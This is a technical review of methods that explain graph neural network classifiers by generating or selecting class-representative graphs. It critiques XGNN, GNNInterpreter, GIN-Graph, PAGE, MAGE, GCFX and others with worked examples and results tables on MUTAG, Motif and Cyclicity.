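Laird and colleagues first used a classifier with 99.58% accuracy to check that XInsight could generate graphs with and without rings, and then applied it to a MUTAG classifier with 89% accuracy. They generated 16 compounds, computed the network's embedding of each, and projected the embeddings onto a plane, where they saw five groups. To find out what distinguished the groups, they estimated each compound's lipophilicity, which is its tendency to dissolve in fats rather than in water. The groups differed in lipophilicity, and mutagenic compounds generally had higher values than non-mutagenic ones. They then drew 32 real compounds from MUTAG, half from each class, and found that the mutagenic ones again had higher values,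 with a mean of 4.14 compared with 2.18 for the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Laird and colleagues take this as evidence that XInsight can uncover a relationship that the network has learned. The analysis needs a set of graphs to compare, so a single maximum would not have been enough. But the evidence about the network is weak. There are only sixteen compounds in five groups, or about three per group. The test on real compounds concerns the dataset rather than the network, and Debnath and colleagues had already reported in 1991 that water-repelling compounds in it tend to be more mutagenic. A network that counted fused carbon rings would also favour lipophilic molecules, without responding to lipophilicity itself. One of the five groups also contradicts the pattern, because the network classed its compounds as mutagenic despite their low lipophilicity. Laird and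 colleagues suggest that the classifier may be wrong about such compounds, or that another factor is at work.

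## What a high-scoring graph shows about a class

The *XGNN* paper by Yuan and colleagues proposes generating graphs to gain a "generic understanding" of a trained network. Such a graph directly shows only that the network assigns at least one graph to the class with a certain probability. Concluding that it shows how the network recognises the class requires assuming that the graph is typical, that a single pattern accounts for the whole class, that this pattern is what raises the score, and that a person can infer the right rule from the graph.

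In *GNNAnatomy*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) dispute three assumptions of this kind: that maximising the network's confidence produces representative explanations, that one explanation is enough for a class, and that explanations can be trusted without further checks. Their objection to the third is that most papers check an explanation only by its class probability, which the search has just maximised.

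### High-scoring graphs are often extreme

Wang and Shen tested *GNNInterpreter* on Cyclicity, a dataset in which a graph belongs to the red or green cyclic class if it has a ring whose edges are all that colour. Every training graph in these two classes has exactly one ring, but the graphs that GNNInterpreter generated for them have several. The network's confidence rose with each additional ring, so the search kept adding them.

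The example graph for MUTAG's non-mutagenic class contains no oxygen, although every real member of the class does, because all the molecules in MUTAG are nitro compounds. Wang and Shen nevertheless consider the lack of oxygen fully consistent with what is known about the dataset. Lu and colleagues drew ten molecules from each class and found carbon rings with NO<sub>2</sub> or NH<sub>2</sub> groups attached in both, with more of them in the mutagenic class. They warn that a user who never looks at real examples could wrongly conclude that non-mutagenic molecules lack these structures.

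For the mutagenic class, GNNInterpreter generated an example with five nitro groups. To test how the number of nitro groups affects the network's output, Wang and Shen took 1,000 random graphs of five to ten nodes and attached five three-node groups to each. They varied how many of the five were nitro groups and used random groups for the rest.

| Nitro groups | Average mutagenic probability | Graphs classified as mutagenic, out of 1,000 |
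|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 83 |
| 3 | 0.241 | 242 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 604 |
| 5 | 0.929 | 929 |

The explanation graph correctly showed that nitro groups count as evidence for the mutagenic class, but it is a poor guide to typical mutagens. Five nitro groups take up 15 atoms, which would leave about three for everything else in the average MUTAG molecule of 17.93 atoms. Even the four groups needed to bring the average above one half would take up 12. Most real mutagens presumably have fewer than four, yet the classifier recognises mutagens with few errors. It must be using something besides nitro groups, perhaps the carbon rings, which the random test graphs did not reproduce.

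The average probabilities are almost the same as the proportions of graphs classified as mutagenic, which suggests that the network's output is close to 0 or 1 for most graphs. Going from two nitro groups to three causes the network to classify roughly another 16% of the graphs as mutagenic, rather than raising every graph's probability to about 0.24. Which graphs change class depends on the rest of the graph.

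Wang and Shen conclude that the network responds to the number of nitro groups. But their classifier averages the node vectors, so it probably responds to the share of the graph that consists of nitro groups. Every test graph had between 20 and 25 nodes, so the number and the share rose together and the experiment could not separate their effects.

A search for the maximum also misses graphs that the network puts in the class with less confidence, which Lu and colleagues call partially learned. If a network gives one kind of molecule a probability of 0.99 and another kind 0.65, it puts both in the class, but the search favors the first kind.

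Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, propose a way to measure how much of a class is left out. They take all the graphs that the network assigns to the class and compute what fraction have an embedding close to that of at least one explanation graph. They call this fraction the coverage. To decide what counts as close, they use a bound $L$ on how much the class probability can change per unit of distance between embeddings, and set the radius to $1/(2L)$. The probabilities of two graphs within this radius can differ by at most $L \cdot 1/(2L) = 1/2$. (In the experiments they used the angle between embeddings, with a radius derived in the same way.)

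Saha and Bandyopadhyay produced ten graphs for MUTAG's mutagenic class with each of three explainers. GNNInterpreter's graphs had an average class probability of 0.987 but a coverage of only 0.411. XGNN's graphs had a slightly lower class probability, 0.966, but a coverage of 0.773. PAGE, which looks for patterns in the dataset instead of generating them, had a class probability of 0.992 and a coverage of 0.778. The margin of error for coverage was 0.117, so GNNInterpreter's shortfall is too large to be noise. Saha and Bandyopadhyay attribute the shortfall to disconnected and chemically invalid graphs. Coverage only measures similarity, however, so a real molecule's embedding can be close to an explanation graph's even if the molecule doesn't contain the pattern that a person sees in that graph.

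### A class with more than one pattern

When a search on the two-motif classifier returns a graph with motif A, the result is correct but contains no information about B. The search could return the same graph with the same score even if 90% of the positive graphs in the data contained only B. Repeating the search may not find B either. If one run in ten ends at B, five runs will all miss it 59% of the time.

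Saha and Bandyopadhyay trained a network on a dataset much like this example. Each graph in one class had either stars or lollipops (a fully connected cluster with a tail) attached to a random base, but never both. The other class had either grids or trees. For each class, they put together one set of explanation graphs that included both shapes and another that included only one. The average class scores were similar, but the sets with both shapes had much higher coverage. Adding more graphs of the same shape soon stopped increasing coverage, because the new graphs were close to class members that were already covered.

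The researchers knew the shapes in advance and assembled the sets by hand, so the experiment shows that coverage can reveal a missing pattern, but not that any explainer finds both. In the earlier *Graphon-Explainer*, Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2024) proposed a generator meant to produce diverse patterns for a class. Nothing in even a diverse set shows whether it is complete. A pattern that no run has found lowers coverage only if the real graphs used to measure coverage include that pattern.

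### How GNNAnatomy looks for patterns in real graphs

Lu and colleagues fit a global surrogate to the network's outputs on the dataset instead of generating graphs. They describe each graph by 29 numbers, one for each kind of graphlet (a small connected subgraph) with three to five nodes. Each number is that kind's share of all the graphlets of its size in the graph. The surrogate is a single linear layer followed by softmax, trained to reproduce the network's probabilities from these numbers. Graphs with intermediate probabilities influence the fit, as do those with probabilities near 0 or 1.

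The explanation for a class is the graphlet that contributes most to the class score on average, where a contribution is the graphlet's frequency times its weight. A graphlet that is common everywhere can win by this criterion, so Lu and colleagues also compute a contrasting explanation for pairs of classes. Their formula simplifies to choosing the graphlet with the largest value of

$$(\bar f_0 - \bar f_1)\,(w_0 - w_1)$$

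where $\bar f_0$ and $\bar f_1$ are the graphlet's average frequencies in the two classes, and $w_0$ and $w_1$ are its weights for them. A high value requires both that the graphlet is more common in one class and that the surrogate treats it as evidence for that class.

Lu and colleagues used this to test whether one explanation is enough for a class of Reddit threads. The nodes are users, an edge means that one user replied to another, and the network separates discussions from question-and-answer threads. They plotted the graphs by network embedding and by graphlet frequencies, and found the discussions spread out. Some branched a great deal, while others centred on a few users and branched little. When they selected the branching discussions together with nearby question-and-answer threads, the contrasting explanation was a star with an extra branch. For the centralised discussions, it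 was two central users connected to all the rest, a pattern typical of question-and-answer threads.

The formula does not fully support Lu and colleagues' inference that the network uses different evidence for the two groups. The weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ come from one fit to the whole dataset, so they are the same for both selections, and only the frequencies can have changed the answer. The result shows that a star with an extra branch describes some discussions badly, but a network that applied one fixed rule to every thread could also produce this result.

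Lu and colleagues used BA-2Motifs to test what causes the prediction. A house is a five-node ring with one extra edge, which divides the ring into a triangle and a square. GNNAnatomy explained the house class by the triangle alone, and they warn that the network might classify any graph with a triangle as a house. They checked this by deleting edges. An explanatory graphlet is necessary if removing its edges changes the predicted probability a lot, and sufficient if removing all the other edges hardly changes it. Deleting the triangles changed the predictions for house graphs substantially.

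This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the graph and observed the effect. But the network cannot be detecting triangles themselves. Lu and colleagues gave every node the same features, and a message-passing network with identical node features cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six nodes. The surrogate can, because triangles make up all the three-node graphlets in the first graph and none in the second. It therefore uses a quantity that the network cannot compute in general. In BA-2Motifs, triangles must correlate with something the network can compute, such as how many neighbours the nodes around the motif have.

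Deletion results are also hard to interpret for the Reddit threads. Removing the typical pattern from a question-and-answer thread often leaves a graph with more branching, which the network associates with discussions. Lu and colleagues note that the prediction may then change because of the added branching, not the loss of the original pattern. In discussions, branching was so common that it remained after they deleted 40% of the edges, and the predictions hardly changed, so a small change after deletion can mean that the pattern survived.

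### Classes that the network predicts by default

A network that separates two classes needs evidence for only one of them. It can learn a constant, called a bias term, that makes it predict class 0 unless it finds motif B. The graphs in class 0 may all contain a motif A, but the network never uses it, so an explainer that looks for A will not find it. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer pointed out this problem in 2021, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their work. Wang and Shen call the problem the bias attribution issue.

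For example, a search for the graph that the two-motif classifier scores as most negative could return a chain, a star or any other ordinary graph without A and B, because all of them have a negative probability of 0.88. The rule is that both motifs are absent, and no example graph can show that. Someone given a star as the explanation will naturally assume that the network detects stars.

Scoring random graphs is a simple way to detect a default class. In the comparison with XGNN, random graphs had an average non-mutagenic probability of 0.932 on Wang and Shen's MUTAG classifier. A generated graph with a non-mutagenic probability of 1.000 therefore doesn't show which features, if any, the network uses to recognize that class. A mutagenic probability of 1.000 is more informative, because random graphs average only 0.068. The experiment with nitro groups also suggests that non-mutagenic is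 the default, since the network classified 984 of the 1,000 graphs as non-mutagenic when they had no nitro groups.

Yuan and colleagues inferred their chlorine rule from graphs that XGNN generated for the non-mutagenic class of another MUTAG classifier. If that classifier had the same default, chlorine may have appeared in the graphs simply because it did not lower the score. A random baseline would have helped settle this.

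Default classes seem to be common. The networks gave Wang and Shen's random graphs an average probability of 0.962 for the acyclic class of Cyclicity and 0.857 for that of Is_Acyclic. The second figure is surprising because random graphs of this kind almost always contain rings when they have about 28 nodes, the average size in Is_Acyclic. They were Gabriel graphs, made by scattering points on a plane and joining two points if no other point lay inside the circle whose diameter is the line between them. The Is_Acyclic network had a test accuracy of 1.000, yet it classified most of these graphs wrongly, apparently because their rings did not resemble those it had learned to detect.

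A classifier with more than two classes can also have a default class. Saha and Bandyopadhyay trained a classifier on four shapes attached to random graphs, then compared the scores of explanation sets made of the correct shapes with those of sets made of random graphs. The correct shapes scored higher for three classes, but for the lollipop class the random graphs scored higher than actual lollipops, although their coverage was much lower. The network also classified random graphs of a different type as lollipops with high confidence. It had evidently learned to predict "lollipop" when it detected no clear sign of a star, grid or tree.

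Two independent analyses suggest that networks treat the ring class of the house-or-ring task as a default. *DT+GNN* (2022) builds a graph neural network from decision trees, so a person can read its rules directly. On this task, it learned to identify houses and treated rings as "not houses". Lu and colleagues reached the same conclusion about an ordinary network from their deletion test. Yet their method, GNNAnatomy, gave a five-node ring as its explanation for the ring class. The graphs in the class share that ring, but the network can apparently classify them without it.

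### Reading a rule off an explanation graph

Even if a generated graph contains the pattern that matters, someone still has to work out which of its properties are essential. Wang and Shen tested two such interpretations on the Motif dataset, whose nodes have five colours. House-X is a house with both diagonals drawn in the square, and Complete-4 is four nodes all joined to each other. For both classes, GNNInterpreter produced graphs that had a probability of 1 but did not match the motif.

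Wang and Shen compared each generated graph with the true motif and noted what the two had in common. For House-X, they inferred that the network assigns the class when the orange and red nodes each have three neighbours, not counting purple ones, and the green and blue nodes each have four neighbours of different colours. For Complete-4, they inferred that every node should have three neighbours of different colours. They then constructed decoys, other motifs that satisfy the inferred rules, and attached each to the same 5,000 base graphs. A correct classifier would put every graph with a decoy in the class "Others".

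| Motif attached | Graphs classified as the target class, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|
| House-X itself | 4,990 |
| Eight House-X decoys | 2,749 to 4,403 |
| Complete-4 itself | 5,000 |
| Six Complete-4 decoys | 2,969 to 3,033 |
| A seventh Complete-4 decoy | 2 |

The results for House-X support the inferred rule. On average, the network misclassified 66% of graphs with decoys, although its test accuracy was 0.9964. The rule does not fully explain the network's predictions, since the true motif did considerably better than any decoy.

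The rule as worded is incomplete for Complete-4. The seventh decoy also satisfies it, but the network put 4,994 of the 5,000 graphs with this decoy in "Others". Some further condition must separate this decoy from the other six. The rule does not specify, for instance, which colours the nodes must have. Wang and Shen discuss only the six successful decoys and conclude that their analysis was correct.

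The experiment also had no comparison group of motifs that break the rule, so it did not test whether the network accepts any dense cluster of coloured nodes. This is unlikely, because the training graphs in "Others" contained one of the four motifs with a random edge removed. Removing any edge from House-X or Complete-4 leaves some node with too few neighbours, which breaks the inferred rules, and the network's high accuracy means that it rejects nearly all of these graphs. The training data did not include motifs with the right neighbours but the wrong overall shape, so training did not discourage the network from relying on neighbours alone.

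More training would not entirely remove the problem. If each pair of opposite corners of a cube has its own colour, every corner has three neighbours, one in each of the other three colours. The same is true of every node in a Complete-4 whose nodes have those four colours, one each. Message passing therefore gives nodes of the same colour the same vector in both graphs. This network averages its node vectors, so it must give the cube and Complete-4 identical probabilities, whatever its weights. Once the motifs are attached to a base graph, the network can detect differences near the point of attachment or in the motif's share of the graph.

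Wang and Shen inferred similar rules for other classes without testing them. In their Shape dataset, for example, they suggest that the network recognises a wheel by several triangles that share a node. This remains a guess until someone scores graphs that contain such triangles but are not wheels.

Sometimes the generated graph is itself a counterexample, so no rule has to be inferred from it. In the ColorConsistency dataset, a graph is consistent if each edge has the colour obtained by mixing the colours of its two end nodes, so a single wrong edge makes the graph inconsistent. GNNInterpreter's graph for the consistent class contained wrong edges, but the network still classified it as consistent. This one graph proves that the network does not apply the true definition, even though its accuracy is 0.9963.

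### Sufficient, necessary and common patterns

A pattern is sufficient if adding it to a graph makes the network predict the class, and necessary if removing it makes the network stop predicting the class. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) combines the two properties into the probability that an explanation has both, and presents a method that looks for explanations with a high lower bound on that probability. A pattern can have one property without the other. In the two-motif classifier, A is sufficient in every graph, but it is not necessary in a graph that also contains B, because removing A leaves the class probability at 0.88.

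A high score shows directly that the whole generated graph is sufficient to produce the class prediction. Whether a pattern inside it is sufficient in other surroundings has to be tested, and Wang and Shen's results varied widely. House-X produced the expected prediction in 4,990 of 5,000 base graphs. A single nitro group did so in 35 of 1,000, even though nitro groups were the most prominent feature of the mutagenic explanation.

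Sufficient patterns can also contain more than the network needs. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber et al., 2021) studies a task in which a network predicts a node's position in a house. The network predicted correctly in nearly all cases from the whole house, from the triangle alone, or from the square alone. A generated graph of a complete house would therefore be sufficient for the prediction, but it would not show that the network needs the whole house.

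How common a pattern is depends on the data, which a search for the maximum does not consult. The definition of a model-level explanation that Chen and colleagues use, a pattern that commonly appears in the graphs assigned to the class, therefore requires a separate count. For the two-motif classifier, a run that returns a graph with A supports some claims and leaves others open:

| Claim | Is it true? | Does the score of 0.88 support it? | What would test it |
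|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: some graph with A is classified as positive | yes | yes | nothing more is needed |
| Sufficiency: A makes a graph positive | yes | yes for the generated graph, not yet for others | attaching A to many different graphs |
| Necessity: removing A makes a positive graph negative | not if it also contains B | no | removing A from real positive graphs |
| Completeness: every positive graph contains A | no | no | looking for positive graphs without A |
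| Frequency: most positive graphs contain A | depends on the data | no | counting A in the graphs classified as positive |

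## Keeping generated graphs close to the data

Nothing keeps a search for the highest class score near the training data. In the two-motif classifier, training did not determine the logit of the fragment left after cutting out both motifs. Suppose one such fragment gets a logit of 6. No graph in the dataset scores above 2, so an unconstrained search will return the fragment, and the reader will learn nothing about A or B.

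Accidents like this are likely because there are so many possible graphs. Ten atoms of MUTAG's seven types can form more than $10^{15}$ different graphs, most of them chemically impossible, while the dataset has only 188 molecules. Suppose the logits of meaningless graphs follow a normal distribution with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2. Only about one in 30,000 would have a logit of at least 6, but among $10^{15}$ graphs that is still tens of billions that the search could find.

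Wang and Shen demonstrated this drift on MUTAG's mutagenic class. They removed the term in GNNInterpreter's objective that favours embeddings similar to the class average, and compared two graphs generated with the term to two generated without it. The graphs made without the term had much higher logits but contained no nitro groups. The experiment with random graphs showed that nitro groups raise this network's score, but some other structure, which may not occur in any real molecule, raises it further. A graph with that structure accurately shows how the network behaves on some possible graphs, but it is little help in predicting how the network will treat a new real molecule.

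### Weighing the score against the probability of the graph

The usual remedy is to reward a graph for being probable as well as for scoring highly:

$$G^* = \underset{G}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \big[\log P(c\mid G) + \lambda \log p(G)\big]$$

Here $P(c\mid G)$ is the network's probability for class $c$, $p(G)$ is the probability of drawing $G$ from the data (often called the prior), and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prior. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula reduces to the original search, which returns the most extreme graph. With $\lambda = 1$, the two logarithms add up to $\log\big(P(c\mid G)\,p(G)\big)$, the log of the joint probability of drawing $G$ and assigning it to $c$. Dividing this joint probability by $P(c)$ gives $p(G\mid c)$. Since $P(c)$ is the same for every graph, the graph that maximizes the formula is also the most probable graph within the class.

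Suppose the fragment with a logit of 6 has a data probability of 0.0001, and a graph with motif A has a logit of 2 and a data probability of 0.3. Their log class probabilities are −0.002 and −0.127, so the fragment's is higher by 0.124. The log data probability of the graph with A is higher by $\log(0.3/0.0001) = 8.01$. The graph with A therefore scores higher overall when $8.01\lambda$ exceeds 0.124, or when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.016. The table also includes an ordinary graph that has neither motif, with a logit of −2 and a data probability of 0.6.

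| $\lambda$ | Fragment | Graph with A | Ordinary negative graph | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −2.13 | fragment |
| 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −2.13 | fragment |
| 0.1 | −0.92 | −0.25 | −2.18 | graph with A |
| 1 | −9.21 | −1.33 | −2.64 | graph with A |
| 3 | −27.63 | −3.74 | −3.66 | ordinary negative graph |

In the last row, the prior is so strong that the graph generated to explain the positive class is one that the network classifies as negative. This happens for any $\lambda$ above 2.9.

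A very small weight is enough to make the fragment rank below the graph with A, because a log probability can never exceed zero. The graph with A is already at −0.13, so no other graph's log probability can exceed it by more than 0.13. Logits have no upper limit. If the search maximises the logit instead, as GNNInterpreter does, the fragment leads by 4 and $\lambda$ has to exceed 0.50. For a fragment with a logit of 20, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 2.25. A weight that works for one network can therefore be far too small for another.

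The prior does not help with classes that have more than one pattern. If graphs with B also have a logit of 2 but are rarer than graphs with A, any positive $\lambda$ selects A every time.

### Hand-written rules and average embeddings

The true $p(G)$ is unknown for real data, so every method uses a substitute. XGNN's valency rules in effect assign a prior of zero to graphs that break a rule and an equal prior to all others. Since $\log 0$ is minus infinity, any positive weight on the prior rules out the forbidden graphs, and the permitted graphs are ranked by class score alone. The rules therefore still allow graphs that are possible but improbable. Shin, Kim and Shin (2022), in *PAGE*, applied XGNN to a network trained to recognise molecules with a benzene ring. XGNN generated six carbon atoms but did not close them into a ring, and an open chain of carbon atoms breaks no valency rule.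 Wang and Shen point out that some regularities can't be turned into rules at all.

The similarity term with weight $\mu$, used in place of $\log p(G)$, can impose only a limited penalty because a cosine lies between −1 and 1. With $\mu = 10$, as for MUTAG, a graph whose embedding is at right angles to the average loses only 10 points compared with a perfectly aligned one. A strange graph like this would still score higher if its logit were 11 points higher. The true $\log p(G)$ would keep falling as graphs became less probable.

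A larger $\mu$ would not solve the problem, because some violations do not change the embedding. Wang and Shen's MUTAG classifier, which computes the embeddings, is a GCN that averages its node vectors. When all nodes have the same number of neighbours, the weights in a GCN's sum over a node and its neighbours add to 1. If the nodes also share the same features, the sum is the vector they all started with, however many neighbours they have. A ring of six carbon atoms therefore has the same embedding as six carbon atoms all joined to each other. The second graph is chemically impossible because every carbon atom has five neighbours, but no choice of $\mu$ can separate it from the ring.

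The two meaningless graphs that Yue and colleagues found, both for the non-mutagenic class, fit this analysis. In one, nearly all the nodes were joined to each other. The other was close to a long path, which a GCN cannot distinguish from a ring except near its ends. Yu and Gao, in *MAGE* (2024), also judge that the average embedding does not reliably ensure valid molecules.

### Learning to produce realistic graphs

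GIN-Graph, the method that Yue and colleagues propose, learns what real graphs look like through a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. A generator turns a random vector into an adjacency matrix and a feature matrix. A discriminator receives real and generated graphs and learns to give the real ones higher values. The generator minimises

$$L_G + \lambda_c L_c$$

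where $L_G$ is low when the discriminator rates the generated graphs highly, and $L_c$ is low when the network under study assigns them to the target class. The weight $\lambda_c$ is on the class score, so raising it weakens the influence of the data, the opposite of raising $\lambda$ above.

The discriminator can learn regularities that nobody has specified, but it is a GCN too. If it uses the standard update, it cannot distinguish the carbon ring from the fully joined cluster either. Yue and colleagues therefore add a filter based on the number of edges per node. This ratio averages 1.12 in MUTAG's non-mutagenic class, with a standard deviation of 0.044, and they discard graphs more than three standard deviations from that mean. The filter therefore allows ratios from 0.99 to 1.25, which excludes the cluster of six atoms (2.5) and a path of 20 atoms (0.95). It still allows a carbon atom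 with 17 neighbours and three extra edges among them, which has 20 edges for 18 nodes (1.11).

To compare explainers, they combine three numbers into a validation score:

$$v = \sqrt[3]{s\,p\,d}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity to the average embedding, $p$ is the class probability, and $d$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of edges per node moves away from the class average. The path of 20 atoms would score only about 0.08 even with $s = 0.9$ and $p = 1$. Yue and colleagues ran GNNInterpreter with 1,000 different settings and allowed it twice the training time. These are the average scores of each method's 100 best graphs for some of the classes:

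| Class | GIN-Graph | GNNInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, mutagenic | 0.876 | 0.417 |
| MUTAG, non-mutagenic | 0.751 | 0.675 |
| Motif, House | 0.748 | 0.012 |
| Motif, House-X | 0.675 | 0.009 |
| Motif, Complete-4 | 0.704 | 0.141 |
| Cyclicity, green cyclic | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| Cyclicity, acyclic | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |

GIN-Graph's graphs are closer to the data in most classes. But two of the three factors in the score measure this closeness, so a high score is only partly evidence about the network. In the last two classes, even GIN-Graph's ten best graphs have an average score below 0.01. The paper still calls acceptable its examples for these classes, which were selected by eye using prior knowledge of the datasets.

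The House, House-X and Complete-4 results depend on shrinking the training graphs first. Graphs in the Motif dataset have more than 50 nodes on average and the motifs only four or five, so a generator that imitates whole graphs mostly learns the background. Yue and colleagues repeatedly deleted about a tenth of the nodes, keeping only the deletions that did not lower the class probability. (The paper gives the opposite condition, but that would have destroyed the motifs, which in fact survived.) GIN-Graph reproduced all four motifs when trained on the shrunken graphs, but produced a dense cluster attached to a sparse graph when trained on the originals.

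They also found that removing the motifs cut the network's accuracy from above 99% for every motif class to 0.17% or less, so the motifs are necessary. Yet the embeddings of the bare motifs lay far from those of the graphs containing them, so a bare house, for example, is off-distribution for this network. A prior that favours typical embeddings therefore steers the search away from the bare motif, which is the smallest and most readable explanation.

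Diffusion models offer another way to learn the distribution. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (Das and Heindorf, 2026) presents DiGNNExplainer, which uses the graph generator DiGress. During training, DiGress corrupts real graphs step by step, randomly changing the types of nodes and edges, with "no edge" as one of the types, until only noise remains. It learns to reverse these steps and can then turn fresh noise into new graphs. Every edge in the intermediate graphs is either present or absent, unlike the fractional edges in GNNInterpreter's search.

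DiGNNExplainer generates 1,536 graphs, 256 in each of six sizes, without steering generation towards a class. It discards those that connect node types that are never connected in the data, then picks the remaining graph with the highest score for each class. The number of samples plays the role of $\lambda$, because drawing more samples weakens the prior. If the generator reproduced the data distribution perfectly, the fragment with a probability of 0.0001 would appear in 1,536 samples about 14% of the time, and would then be picked. In 100,000 samples it would almost certainly appear.

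DiGNNExplainer also generates realistic node features, which earlier class-level explainers mostly reduced to a node type. In DBLP, a citation network of authors, papers, terms and conferences, the task is to predict an author's research area, and each author has a list of keywords. Das and Heindorf train a second diffusion model for these keywords, with a separate version for each research area. Their explanation graphs for DBLP have an average class probability of 0.999, compared with 0.561 for GNNInterpreter. But GNNInterpreter explained a different model, a GCN trained on a simplified dataset without keywords. When DiGNNExplainer explained that GCN, its average was 0.641, so most of the gap comes from the change of model and data. DiGNNExplainer is also slow, taking 6,910 seconds on MUTAG, compared with 5 for GNNInterpreter.

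### Reusing pieces of real graphs

A generator can also stay close to the data by building from pieces of real graphs. Yu and Gao's MAGE, designed for molecules, assembles them from whole motifs, such as rings and bonded pairs of atoms. Adding a benzene ring in one step avoids the incomplete rings that an atom-by-atom method has to form first.

MAGE first breaks the dataset's molecules into motifs and works out which ones matter for each class. It runs the network on each molecule and each of its motifs to obtain their embeddings. It then learns weights for the motifs, adding up to 1 within each molecule, such that the network's classifier gives the same output for the weighted sum of the motif embeddings as for the molecule's own embedding. A motif's score for a class is its weight in each molecule times that molecule's probability of belonging to the class, averaged over the molecules that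 contain the motif.

For example, suppose a nitro group has a weight of 0.7 in a molecule with a mutagenic probability of 0.9, and a weight of 0.5 in another with a probability of 0.2. The nitro group's score for the mutagenic class is (0.63 + 0.10)/2 = 0.365. If a carbon ring has the remaining weight in both molecules, its score is (0.27 + 0.10)/2 = 0.185. MAGE keeps the motifs that score above a chosen threshold.

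The generator is a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress each molecule into a random vector and rebuild the molecule from that vector. It represents the molecule as a tree of motifs and builds the tree from the top down, predicting at each motif whether to attach another and which one. The same motifs can often fit together in several ways, so MAGE picks the arrangement with the highest class score.

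On six molecular datasets, Yu and Gao measure the generated molecules' average class probability and the share that are valid. MAGE's construction method largely ensures validity, so validity doesn't indicate whether MAGE has found the motifs that the network uses. The scoring step always credits some motif, because the weights in each molecule add up to 1. If the network predicts the non-mutagenic class by default, the motifs in non-mutagenic molecules will still receive high scores for that class, although none of them caused the prediction.

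PAGE goes further and takes its explanation directly from the training graphs. Shin and colleagues collect the embeddings of all graphs that the network assigns to a class and divide them into clusters. In each cluster they select the three graphs nearest the centre and look for a subgraph that the three have in common. PAGE scores trios of nodes, one from each graph, by multiplying their three vectors position by position and adding up the results. The score is high when the same positions are large in all three vectors. The search starts from the highest-scoring trio and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring trio of neighbours. This produces one subgraph in each of the three graphs, and PAGE keeps the one with the highest class probability. It repeats the search from up to five starting points and returns the best result as the prototype.

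Clustering may let PAGE find several patterns in one class. In a dataset where some graphs of the same class contained one house and others two, the embeddings formed separate clusters, although the network was never given labels for the number of houses. PAGE returned a prototype for each cluster. With the two-motif classifier, it could return both A and B if the network's embeddings separate them. But Shin and colleagues assume that the number of patterns is known in advance, which they call the method's main limitation.

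The prototypes were scored against the known motifs by dividing the number of correctly recovered parts by the number of parts in either graph. PAGE scored 0.667 for benzene rings and 0.524 for houses, while XGNN scored 0.250 for both. This score measures agreement with the data. PAGE matches similar nodes across graphs and uses the class score only to choose among the candidates, so a structure common to all the selected graphs can enter the prototype without affecting the prediction. A subgraph cut out of a real graph can also be off-distribution, as the bare motifs were in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

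### Changing real graphs as little as possible

*GCFX* instead explains a network with counterfactuals, which are altered versions of real graphs that stay as similar as possible to the originals but that the network assigns to another class. Its generator encodes each graph twice, once with its own label and once with the opposite label. It replaces every node's vector with the closest entry in a learned list of 1,024 local patterns, then decodes the opposite-label version into a new graph. Training penalises the generator if the new graph differs too much from the original or if the network does not change its prediction.

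This yields several counterfactuals per input, far too many to read in total, so GCFX selects a summary of 50 for each real dataset or 20 for each synthetic one. A counterfactual covers a graph if turning one into the other takes few enough edits. GCFX repeatedly adds the counterfactual that covers the most graphs not yet covered. Suppose one candidate covers graphs 1 to 4, another covers 3, 4 and 5, and a third covers 5 and 6. GCFX picks the first and then the third, because the third adds two new graphs and the second would add only one. This measure of coverage counts edits to real graphs, whereas Saha and Bandyopadhyay's compares embeddings.

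| Dataset | GCFX | GCFExplainer | CLEAR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5Motif (synthetic) | 41.3% | 33.2% | 20.4% |
| Mutagenicity | 59.8% | 53.3% | 23.7% |
| AIDS | 31.9% | 27.3% | 11.4% |
| BBBP | 29.9% | 28.8% | 13.8% |

GCFExplainer looks for counterfactuals by randomly editing real graphs, and some of the molecules it produced had a fluorine atom with four bonds or a carbon atom with six. CLEAR+ combines a generator of counterfactuals for single inputs with the same kind of selection. GCFX has the highest coverage on all four datasets, but its lead on BBBP is only about one percentage point, and the paper gives no measure of variation for these figures. On the three molecular datasets, GCFExplainer needed slightly smaller changes on average. GCFX's summary leaves about 40% of the target molecules uncovered at best, and about 70% on AIDS and BBBP.

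The explanation is the difference between a counterfactual and its original, so the two have to be read together. If the two-motif classifier receives a graph with A and a long carbon chain, a good counterfactual breaks A and leaves the chain alone. For a negative graph, a good counterfactual adds A or B. When a class is predicted by default, a counterfactual is more useful than a high-scoring example because it shows what change moves a graph out of the class.

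### Patterns that come from the data and not the network

The main objection to all these methods is that a strong prior can put the data's patterns into an explanation whether or not the network uses them. For example, a search without a prior can leave out the carbon chain that accompanies A in the training graphs. Suppose graphs with A and the chain have a data probability of 0.3, and graphs with A alone have 0.001. Both have a logit of 2, so with any positive $\lambda$ the graphs with the chain score higher. Generating graphs then loses a main advantage over looking through the dataset.

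If the network has learned nothing and gives every graph the same probability, the class term has no effect and the formula returns the most common graph in the data. The result is more misleading if the prior was fitted to the target class alone, because the prior then favours the features that distinguish that class. An untrained network would then appear to recognise mutagens by their nitro groups. Several methods use class labels in this way. GNNInterpreter averages the embeddings of one class, and DiGNNExplainer trains separate keyword generators for different research areas.

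Das and Heindorf's results contain a real example. They measured both the average class probability of each explanation and the share of the class's known motifs that appear in it. They call the second measure "ground-truth faithfulness", but it is a comparison with the data and does not involve the network. On BA-3Motif, whose three classes contain a house, a cycle or a grid, the two measures rank the explainers differently:

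| Explainer | Average class probability | Share of known motifs present |
|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 0.333 | 0.296 |
| GNNInterpreter | 0.485 | 0.453 |
| D4Explainer (an earlier diffusion method) | 0.666 | 0.213 |
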